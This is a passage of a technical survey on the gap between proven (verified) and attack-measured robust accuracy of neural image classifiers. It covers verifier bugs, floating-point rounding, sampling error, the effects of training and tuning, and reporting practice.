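The annual verification contest settles disagreements in much the same way. A tool that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and a valid counterexample overrules any proof. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests let a counterexample miss the constraints by a small tolerance. This slightly enlarged the perturbation set, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, the counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run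 the network on that input in a fixed software version. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overrule another tool's proof. An evaluator can use a similar rule and separately check adversarial examples with margins very close to zero.

### Verifiers with bugs

Comparing a verifier's results with an attack's exposes a false proof only if the attack finds an adversarial example. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks with planted adversarial examples. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near a corner of the perturbation set, where every input value changes by at least 98% of ε. They trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, and used adversarial training to keep its answers correct elsewhere. They discarded every planted example that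 AutoAttack or PGD could find with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 inputs for which any proof of robustness is false.

Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two of the four networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of values by its mean. Both tools relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which treated the patches as lying edge to edge and so computed wrong bounds, without a warning, on networks where they don't. The developers have fixed the bug, but the case shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

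The third was the 2023 version of Marabou, which gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 planted inputs on three networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with an external solver. At the 2023 contest, Marabou had also reported proofs for every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark. No tool found a counterexample to any of these problems, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. ACT's 200 proofs in 2026 were for the same benchmark, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks that year, so its proofs need confirmation before they count towards V.

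The contest now includes problems with planted counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every problem had one, so any tool that claimed a proof probably had a bug. The 2026 version also contains problems that several tools proved. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and NeuralSAT gave eight. Another benchmark encodes 100 logic formulas as ReLU networks, each with a counterexample only if the formula has a solution. The proposer knows which formulas have solutions, and therefore knows the correct verdicts.

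Across the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result. Incorrect results include both false proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Agate, an unfinished tool, accounts for 955 of the errors. It received no credit for any counterexample, and its 661 errors on the sentence benchmark almost match the 662 problems there that have a counterexample, so it probably detected violations but failed to document them. Among the leading tools, α,β-CROWN made one error, and Vibecheck and PyRAT made none. However, a false proof is counted only if the correct answer is known or another tool finds a counterexample.

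### Proofs over real numbers and networks in floating point

A proof can also fail in practice even when the verifier has no bug. Most verifiers analyse a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers run it in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. The two versions are different functions, so a correct proof about the real-number version doesn't rule out an adversarial example for the floating-point one.

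Suppose a network computes its margin as

m = ((x + K) − K) − 0.3, with K = 2²³ = 8,388,608.

Suppose the test input is 0.6 and ε = 0.2, so x ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. Over the real numbers, K cancels and the margin is x − 0.3, which is at least 0.1, so the input is robust and a verifier can prove it. In standard 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers just above K are 1 apart, so adding K rounds x to the nearest whole number. The margin is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 at x = 0.6, but 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 at x = 0.4. An attack that runs the floating-point program finds the point x = 0.4.

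The verifier's result V is a lower bound on the robust accuracy of the real-number function, while the attack's result A is an upper bound on the robust accuracy of the program. Neither bound relates the two functions, so V could exceed A. The program's robust accuracy is usually the one that matters, because people use the program.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate a complete verifier's claims. They tested the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST at ε = 0.1 and one for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. From each dataset they took 32 images the verifier had declared robust, and darkened each until the verifier only just declared it robust. They then found the point in the perturbation set where the verifier's margin was smallest, and tried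 random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that point.

They repeated this with five convolution implementations that round differently, and found adversarial examples in 82 of 320 cases. Of the 82, 66 were on CIFAR-10, and 32 used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

All the examples concern images that Jia and Rinard had moved to the edge of robustness, so they don't refute the two networks' verified accuracies of 94.63% and 44.73% on ordinary test images. CROWN's looser bounds also gave some protection. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard were free to choose the weights, they built a network that CROWN declared robust and found adversarial examples for it under all five methods. They warn against verifying at 0.1 and claiming robustness at 0.09999, since rounding errors may be larger than any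 such allowance.

Rounding errors inside the verifier can also cause false proofs. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. The networks contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that certain inputs activate. Rounding errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver conceal this backdoor. Murray describes later work in which the trigger is a feature of the computing environment, such as the order in which a processor adds numbers.

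### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

Murray tested whether Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to cover rounding errors. He used a formally verified ℓ2 certifier that calculates in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network. On three ordinary image classifiers he found false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search over 8-bit images found no false certificates among the certified test images.

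He then altered the networks much as K does in the toy example. In the MNIST network, he added a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy hardly changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. But 24 of those certificates were false at ε = 0.3. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates issued. These are minimum counts, because the search can miss adversarial examples.

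To fix this, Murray subtracts a bound E on the rounding error. If L limits how fast the margin changes and m(x) is the margin the program computes, the new test is

m(x) − Lε − E > 0,

where E covers rounding both at x and everywhere else in the ball. A second version runs the network once more in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of the error, which makes E smaller. The table shows what this does to V, in percent, for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

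| Network | ℓ2 radius | V, real arithmetic | V, allowing for rounding | V, with measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

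With measured rounding, V falls by little more than a point on every network except the one for CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the larger drop there to the inputs, whose length as vectors is much greater relative to the radius. Network size doesn't explain it, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture. In 64-bit arithmetic the allowance for rounding doesn't lower V, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies no images.

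The method covers only fully connected networks so far. Older verifiers that allow for rounding can lose far more verified accuracy. The 32-bit mode of GPUPoly, part of the ERAN toolkit, verified 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 41.26% in real arithmetic. According to Murray, most current tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume real arithmetic in both the network and their own calculations.

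Another approach is to verify the program's code directly. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One checks softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994. On average the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so they are not yet reliable enough to compute V.

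For an ordinary network in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding probably changes V very little, but the evidence for this is searches that found no counterexamples, not a proof. An evaluator should still state which arithmetic V assumes and run the attacks on the network exactly as deployed. A proof over real numbers is not enough if the weights come from an untrusted source or the network runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

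### From the test images to the population

Even a valid interval describes only the images tested. Suppose an evaluator draws 200 images at random, the verifier proves 98 of them robust, and 111 survive the attacks. R is then certainly between 49% and 55.5% on these 200 images. The share of all such images on which the network is robust could lie outside that range, because another 200 images might have given different counts.

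Widening each end of the interval by its own margin of error allows for sampling error. For a share p of n random images, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

- Lower end: 0.49 − 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51/200) = 0.49 − 0.069, or about 42%.
- Upper end: 0.555 + 1.96 × √(0.555 × 0.445/200) = 0.555 + 0.069, or about 62%.

There is roughly a 2.5% chance that the lower end is too high and the same chance that the upper end is too low, so the interval from 42% to 62% contains the population value with at least about 95% confidence. It is 20 points wide, compared with 6.5 for the sample. Most of the added width would remain even if a complete verifier settled all 13 undecided images, and only testing more images can reduce that remainder. With 10,000 images and the same percentages, the interval would be about 48% to 56.5%.

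This calculation requires a random sample, but several papers test only the first 100, 200 or 1,000 images of a test set. In MNIST, the first 5,000 test digits are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, according to its creators, so results on the first few hundred may overstate robust accuracy on the whole set. Drawing the images at random with a published seed avoids this problem and takes no extra computation.

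A report must state the error rate every time it gives a bound that holds only with some probability. For example, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses random samples to compute bounds that hold with at least 99% confidence.

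## How wide the gap is, by kind of network

Two networks with the same architecture and the same test images can have very different gaps, depending mainly on how they were trained. One may leave 0.01% of the images undecided and the other more than 70%. The best evidence is *CTBENCH* (2025), in which Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained a seven-layer convolutional network with more than 10 million parameters in eight ways, tuned each method, and computed V and A under the ℓ∞ norm for every network.

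### V and A by training method

Two of the eight methods are forms of adversarial training. PGD training uses inputs found by a PGD attack, and EDAC is a newer variant. The other six are certified training methods with interval bounds in the loss:

- IBP, or interval training, computes the loss from the worst scores that interval bounds allow over the whole perturbation set.
- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear backward pass for the output.
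- SABR runs a PGD attack and then computes interval bounds only over a small box around the point it finds.
- TAPS passes intervals through the first part of the network and runs PGD on the rest.
- STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP uses a weighted sum, (1 − τ) × PGD loss + τ × interval loss.

The last four losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. This doesn't affect V, because a sound verifier checks the trained network.

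*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) adds a newer method, AD-CERT. An adversarially trained "teacher" network gives class probabilities for the unperturbed image, and a "student" with the same architecture learns to match them even when its own input is an attacked version of that image. The loss also includes interval bounds, as in MTL-IBP.

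The table gives V to A in percent. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ≈0 to 98.97 | ≈0 to 93.83 | ≈0 to 72.41 | ≈0 to 35.93 | ≈0 to 33.16 |
| EDAC | ≈0 to 98.95 | ≈0 to 95.02 | ≈0 to 72.42 | ≈0 to 42.48 | ≈0 to 33.16 |
| IBP | 98.26 to 98.27 | 93.80 to 94.30 | 55.99 to 56.10 | 35.28 to 35.48 | 19.82 to 19.84 |
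| CROWN-IBP | 98.21 to 98.23 | 93.90 to 94.29 | 57.11 to 57.28 | 32.59 to 32.77 | 22.14 to 22.31 |
| SABR | 98.40 to 98.47 | 93.68 to 94.46 | 63.61 to 65.56 | 35.34 to 36.11 | 20.96 to 21.16 |
| TAPS | 98.52 to 98.58 | 93.95 to 94.66 | 61.27 to 62.62 | 35.25 to 35.69 | 21.58 to 21.71 |
| STAPS | 98.47 to 98.50 | 93.64 to 94.36 | 64.21 to 66.09 | 35.11 to 35.54 | 22.31 to 22.57 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 to 98.44 | 93.90 to 94.55 | 64.41 to 67.69 | 35.41 to 36.02 | 27.73 to 28.49 |
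| AD-CERT | 98.53 to 98.55 | 93.98 to 94.64 | 65.08 to 68.39 | 35.84 to 36.69 | 28.19 to 31.14 |

The gap is at most 3.31 percentage points for every certified training method. For adversarial training it is nearly the whole of A.

The "≈0" entries rest on very little evidence. For each adversarially trained network, Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on only the first ten images, and it proved none of the ten robust within 1,000 seconds per image. If those ten were a random sample, a verifier able to prove 26% of all images robust would fail on all ten about 5% of the time. These runs establish only a lower bound of zero and are not evidence that R itself is near zero.

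The attacks also differ between rows. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks. On the certified networks they used PGD and the verifier's branch-and-bound search for counterexamples, a combination they describe as slightly stronger than AutoAttack on such networks. Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout, so a weaker attack may explain part of AD-CERT's wider gap on TinyImageNet. Every A in the table is still a valid upper bound.

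### Why interval training narrows the gap

Interval bounds ignore how neurons' values depend on each other, so they are loose when positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose two linear layers compute 2x as 3x − x. If x can change by up to r, the output can change by up to 2r, but the interval bound is 3r + r = 4r. If the layers instead compute 2x as 1.5x + 0.5x, the interval bound is 2r, which is exact.

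For two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the true output radius is |W₂W₁| r and the interval radius is |W₂||W₁| r. Mao and colleagues measure "propagation tightness" as the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius, which they extend to whole ReLU networks with a local linear approximation. The ratio is 0.5 for the first version of 2x and 1 for the second.

Interval training penalises loose bounds, so it pushes the weights towards a ratio of 1. This has no drawback in the example. In an image classifier, however, the different paths from a pixel to a score should then all push that score in the same direction, which rules out many useful functions. The network becomes easy to verify but less accurate on unperturbed images, and R cannot exceed that accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy without perturbation was 91.27% with ordinary training, 88.67% with PGD training, 78.82% with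 MTL-IBP and 67.49% with IBP.

A narrow gap therefore doesn't mean that a network is more robust. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has no gap, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

The newer methods restrict the network less. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, tuned MTL-IBP used a weight of only 0.01 on the interval loss, and SABR used a box with a tenth of the training radius. Across the six certified methods at this radius, V rose steadily as propagation tightness fell, and the networks with the highest V had a tightness close to zero.

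At 8/255, MTL-IBP needed a weight of 0.5, and SABR needed a box 0.7 times the radius. These networks are much more restricted than the ones for 2/255, which probably explains why MTL-IBP's gap is 0.61 points at 8/255 but 3.28 points at 2/255. Each radius has its own network, so this is consistent with a larger radius usually making a given network harder to verify.

Melis and colleagues show the trade-off within one method, AD-CERT, by lowering its interval weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. As the weight fell, both A and the accuracy without perturbation rose. V rose at first and then dropped sharply, so the gap between A and V widened.

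### The gap under weaker verifiers

Networks with low propagation tightness need a strong verifier. For the table above, Mao and colleagues ran interval bounds first, then CROWN-IBP bounds, and finally MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, on the images that remained. They also report how much the first two methods prove for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, in percent:

| Training | V, intervals | V, CROWN-IBP bounds | V, with MN-BaB | A |
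|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

MTL-IBP has the lowest V and a gap of 67 points when verified with intervals alone, but the highest V and a gap of 3.28 points when verified with MN-BaB. An evaluator who uses only a fast verifier would therefore rank these six networks in almost the reverse of the correct order.

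Branch and bound works well here because few ReLUs are unstable. In the MTL-IBP network, the share is between 1.53%, found by sampling perturbed images, and 3.42%, found from interval bounds. In the IBP network, it is between 0.97% and 1.26%. Even so, verifying the full test set took about 75 hours for MTL-IBP, twice as long as for IBP.

Using another branch-and-bound verifier would hardly change V. Mao and colleagues compared two of them, MN-BaB and OVAL, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Both tools proved the same 6,436 images robust, and only 15 others were proved robust by just one tool.

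### Comparing two intervals

Network 1 is certainly more robust than network 2 on a test set if V₁ > A₂, because

R₁ ≥ V₁ > A₂ ≥ R₂.

More generally, R₁ − R₂ lies between V₁ − A₂ and A₁ − V₂. If that range includes zero, the bounds don't show which network has the higher robust accuracy. The bounds for both networks must use the same images, norm and radius.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network is certainly more robust than the IBP network, because its V of 64.41 exceeds the IBP network's A of 56.10. The difference in R is between 8.31 and 11.70 points. The bounds don't determine whether MTL-IBP is more robust than STAPS, although MTL-IBP has both the higher V and the higher A. Its R could be anywhere from 1.68 points lower than that of STAPS to 3.48 points higher. Compared with PGD training, its R could be anywhere from 8 points lower to almost 68 points higher.

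Knowing which images are undecided doesn't narrow these ranges. Even if the same images are undecided for both networks, they could all be robust for one network and vulnerable for the other.

Applying the rule to the whole 2/255 column gives a partial order. IBP ranks lowest, CROWN-IBP second lowest and TAPS third lowest. SABR, STAPS, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT are all certainly above TAPS, but their intervals overlap, so their order among themselves is unknown.

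The rule can sometimes place a certified network above an adversarially trained one. On MNIST at 0.3, the PGD network has an A of 93.83%, and CROWN-IBP, TAPS, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT all have a higher V. AD-CERT's teacher also has an A of 93.83%, so the student is certainly more robust than its teacher on these images. The rule cannot place any of the four above EDAC, whose A is 95.02%.

These conclusions concern particular networks and don't show that one training method is better than another, because each training run gives a new network. Mao and colleagues repeated the certified training runs with three random seeds. At 2/255, the average V was 64.00% for MTL-IBP and 63.96% for STAPS, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.27 points. At 8/255, the standard deviation for SABR was 0.62 points, which is more than the range of V across the five best certified methods in *CTBENCH*.

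### How tuning changes the order

The choice of training settings can matter more than the choice of method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods using only one network for each, because every method allows a trade-off between accuracy on unperturbed images and verified accuracy. Instead, they look for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other.

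For each method and dataset, they ran an automated search of 300 training runs that jointly varied the learning rate, training radius, attack settings, loss weights and length of each training phase. They used fast incomplete verifiers to choose promising networks, then verified a selection of the best with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares some of their networks with those of Mao and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy without perturbation, then V, in percent.

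| Dataset and radius | Training | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49, 55.99 | 69.18, 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60, 57.11 | 76.33, 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86, 63.61 | 80.15, 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82, 64.41 | 79.87, 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51, 35.28 | 50.98, 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28, 35.41 | 54.18, 35.27 |
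| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77, 19.82 | 32.12, 21.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58, 20.96 | 40.61, 28.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97, 27.73 | 39.75, 30.67 |

On TinyImageNet, a single comparison of MTL-IBP and SABR can mislead, because the order of the methods depends on which networks are compared. In the results of Mao and colleagues, the MTL-IBP network is certainly more robust than the SABR network, because its V of 27.73% exceeds SABR's A of 21.16%. But the retuned SABR network is also certain to be more robust than that MTL-IBP network, because its V of 28.86% exceeds the MTL-IBP network's A of 28.49%. The retuned MTL-IBP network has the highest V of all, but its order relative to the retuned SABR network is undetermined because Kaulen and colleagues don't give an attack accuracy for either.

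Older methods gained a lot from better settings. CROWN-IBP improved by almost 9 points on unperturbed images and almost 4 points in V at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that one important setting was the weight on the ordinary loss early in training, which later work had dropped. At 8/255, searching for better settings barely raised V. All the methods ended close to 35%, and interval training, the oldest of them, is still on the combined Pareto front.

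Most of these published values are probably too optimistic for new images. In their main experiments, Kaulen and colleagues chose the training settings by their results on the test set, as many earlier studies did. V is still a valid lower bound on R for those test images, but choosing this way favours networks that happen to do well on them. When they chose settings on held-out training images instead, the test results were worse for every method at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255.

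A shorter time limit mattered much less. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 Pareto fronts unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. Evaluators with limited computing power would therefore do better to use it for more training runs than for longer time limits.

Melis and colleagues retrained a competing method, CC-DIST, which also learns from an adversarially trained teacher but copies the teacher's internal features. Using the same teacher and verifier as for their own method, they measured a V of 59.80% for CC-DIST at 2/255, compared with the published 64.60%. They point out that more tuning of CC-DIST or its teacher might reduce this difference.

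Their controlled comparison also shows why V alone can't rank two networks:

| Dataset and radius | Training | V to A, percent | Undecided (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 65.20 to 68.38 | 3.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 59.80 to 69.97 | 10.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 27.68 to 30.68 | 3.00 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 23.57 to 32.66 | 9.09 |

In both pairs, AD-CERT's interval lies entirely inside CC-DIST's. The AD-CERT network therefore has higher verified accuracy, but the CC-DIST network may have higher true robust accuracy.

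### Adversarially trained networks and better verifiers

The verified lower bounds of zero for adversarially trained networks are partly due to network size. Better verifiers have proved considerable robustness on smaller networks. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham et al., 2020) made semidefinite relaxation practical for convolutional networks trained without regard to verification.

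Because the older solver stores a huge matrix, it would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 neurons. SDP-FO never has to store the matrix. It works on the dual problem, in which each constraint becomes a penalty with an adjustable non-negative weight. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time. To improve the weights, it finds the matrix's smallest eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector by multiplying the matrix by a series of vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much work as running the network forwards and backwards. SDP-FO is still slow, taking up to three hours per image for the convolutional networks.

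The table gives results on 500 test images for six networks with ordinary training, adversarial training or a mixture of both, in percent.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | V, linear programming | V, SDP-FO | A under PGD | Undecided (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial (first) | 0.1 | 26.6 | 91.0 | 93.4 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial (second) | 0.1 | 33.2 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 4.8 |
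| MNIST, fully connected, ordinary | 0.05 | 1.8 | 28.0 | 46.6 | 18.6 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.4 | 87.8 | 95.2 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, mixed | 2/255 | 5.8 | 39.6 | 53.0 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial | 2/255 | 2.2 | 32.8 | 64.0 | 31.2 |

The first network is the adversarially trained one from Raghunathan and colleagues, who had proved 82% of their test images robust with the older semidefinite solver. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the tighter result to better starting limits for the hidden neurons, which they took from CROWN instead of interval bounds, so the earlier result understated what the relaxation could prove.

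The gap grows with network size. The small convolutional networks have about 200,000 parameters and the larger one about 2 million. Dathathri and colleagues saw the gap widen further in preliminary tests on still larger networks.

β-CROWN, which left only 6 points undecided on the adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 described earlier, also narrowed the gap on the larger CIFAR-10 network in the table. The results of Wang and colleagues put it at 18.5 points, compared with about 31 for SDP-FO.

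This progress has not extended to the seven-layer networks in *CTBENCH*, which are at least five times larger again. In 2026 Melis and colleagues, using α,β-CROWN, still reported "≈0" for all five of their adversarially trained teachers, again from ten images with 1,000 seconds each. The same architecture trained with AD-CERT reached a V of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For networks of this size, changing the training has so far raised V much more than changing the verifier has.

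### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Lipschitz bounds work best on networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant, such as SortNet. Melis and colleagues quote a V of 40.39% for it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but no attack accuracy. Its accuracy without perturbation, 54.84%, can serve as the upper bound instead, so its R lies between 40.39% and 54.84%. SortNet therefore certainly ranks above every certified network in the first table, where the highest A at this radius is 36.69%, and above the PGD network, at 35.93%. It can't be placed above EDAC, at 42.48%.

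On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP is more robust than SortNet. Its V is 27.73%, while SortNet's R can't be higher than its accuracy without perturbation, which is 25.69%. The advantage of the special architecture therefore depends on the dataset and radius.

For networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, the gap is moderate where both bounds exist. On the eight convolutional networks that Chiu and colleagues tested under the ℓ2 norm, SDP-CROWN's verified lower bound was 3 to 10 percentage points below the attack upper bound.

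### Larger images and the public leaderboard

Certified training gives much lower accuracy on datasets with many classes. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with interval bounds on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of 1/255. V was 6.13% and A was 9.12%. The gap of 2.99 points is about the same as AD-CERT's on TinyImageNet, but because A is so low, it leaves about a third of the images that survived the attack unverified, compared with less than a tenth for AD-CERT.

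The networks with the highest attack accuracy have no useful lower bound at all. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the attack results of 186 networks on RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Networks | Average A, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.12 |
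| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69 |

The best CIFAR-10 network under ℓ∞, a very large residual network, had an A of 75.28% and an accuracy of 93.6% without perturbation. RobustBench doesn't require a verified accuracy, so the proven interval for this network is 0% to 75.28%. No published bound shows that it is more robust than SortNet, whose robust accuracy is at least 40.39%.

It is probably more robust. AutoAttack is a strong test, and on the small MNIST networks for which researchers know R exactly, R was usually closer to A than to V. The average RobustBench network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also classifies 53.44% of images correctly under attack, about as many as AD-CERT's network does with no attack (53.69%). This evidence suggests a high R but doesn't prove it, and a much better attack would undermine it.

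Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy less than training for provable robustness does. Bunzel compared the RobustBench networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the robust networks were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. AD-CERT's network at the same radius is 37.58 points less accurate than an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture.

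### The gap as a distance

The gap can also be measured for each image, as a range of radii. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, look for an image's critical radius, the largest perturbation radius at which the network still classifies every perturbed version of the image correctly. Let s be the largest radius at which the verifier proves the image robust, and t the smallest at which it finds an adversarial example. The critical radius lies between s and t, and t − s is the "verification gap".

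Bosman and colleagues tested 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training on up to 200 images each, using radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Their search repeatedly halves the remaining range of radii. Since some queries run for an hour without an answer, they run two at once, at different radii. If the network proves robust at the larger radius, it is also robust at the smaller one, so the other query can stop. The search can also stop the query at the larger radius if it finds an adversarial example at the smaller one, because that example also lies within the larger radius.

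The verification gap was a single step of 0.002 for all but 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and image. In those 61, a timeout or memory error left a wider gap. This precision took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time per image. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

If A and V are plotted against the radius, the area between the two curves equals the average of t − s over all images, with s and t set to zero for images that the network misclassifies unperturbed. This is because an image counts towards V at radius ε if ε ≤ s and towards A if ε < t, so it is undecided when ε lies between s and t.

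This is also why the same precision in radius can give very different gaps in accuracy. Suppose t − s is 0.002 for every image. If robust accuracy falls by 3 points for each 0.01 increase in radius, about 0.6% of the images are undecided, but if it falls by 30 points, about 6% are. The gap is likely to be widest at the radii where accuracy falls fastest, and reporting V and A at several radii shows where that is.

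Images that are easy to attack on one network tend to be easy to attack on others. Bosman and colleagues found that critical radii correlate strongly across networks for training images and less strongly for test images. The certified networks of Mao and colleagues show a similar pattern. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier failed to prove 2,350 of the 10,000 images robust on any of the six networks. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 35. Two networks tested on different samples of a few hundred images could therefore differ in V only because one sample contained more of these difficult images.

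## Reporting the two numbers, and how papers have confused them

A published interval is useful only if readers can tell which network, images and perturbations it describes, and how hard the evaluator worked on each bound. The table lists what to report, using the MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 as an example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Network and training | Seven-layer convolutional network, MTL-IBP |
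| Norm and radius | ℓ∞, 2/255 |
| Number and choice of inputs | All 10,000 test images |
| Accuracy without perturbation | 78.82% |
| Verified accuracy, V | 64.41% |
| Attack accuracy, A | 67.69% |
| Undecided share | 3.28% |
| Verifier | Interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP bounds, then MN-BaB |
| Time limit | 1,000 seconds per image |
| Attacks | PGD and MN-BaB's own search for counterexamples |

These figures divide the test set into four parts. The network misclassifies 21.18% of the images with no perturbation, the attacks break another 11.13%, the verifier proves 64.41% robust, and 3.28% stay undecided. If the four shares don't add up to 100%, the two bounds probably have different denominators.

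A full entry would also give the number of attack steps and restarts, the software versions, the arithmetic the proofs assume, and a file with the verdict on each image. With that file, anyone can later add a proof or an adversarial example without repeating the rest of the work.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, gives the standard advice on the attack half of an evaluation. It recommends that researchers state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, design attacks for the particular defence, and release their code and weights. It also recommends the union rule, which counts an image as broken if any attack breaks it.

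Some of its checks expose a faulty attack. An attack should do better with many steps than with one, and better with gradients than without them. A larger radius should never lower the success rate, and at a very large radius the attack should almost always succeed. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so on CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, R is at most 10%. If the measured A is much higher, the attack isn't working.

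### One name for opposite bounds

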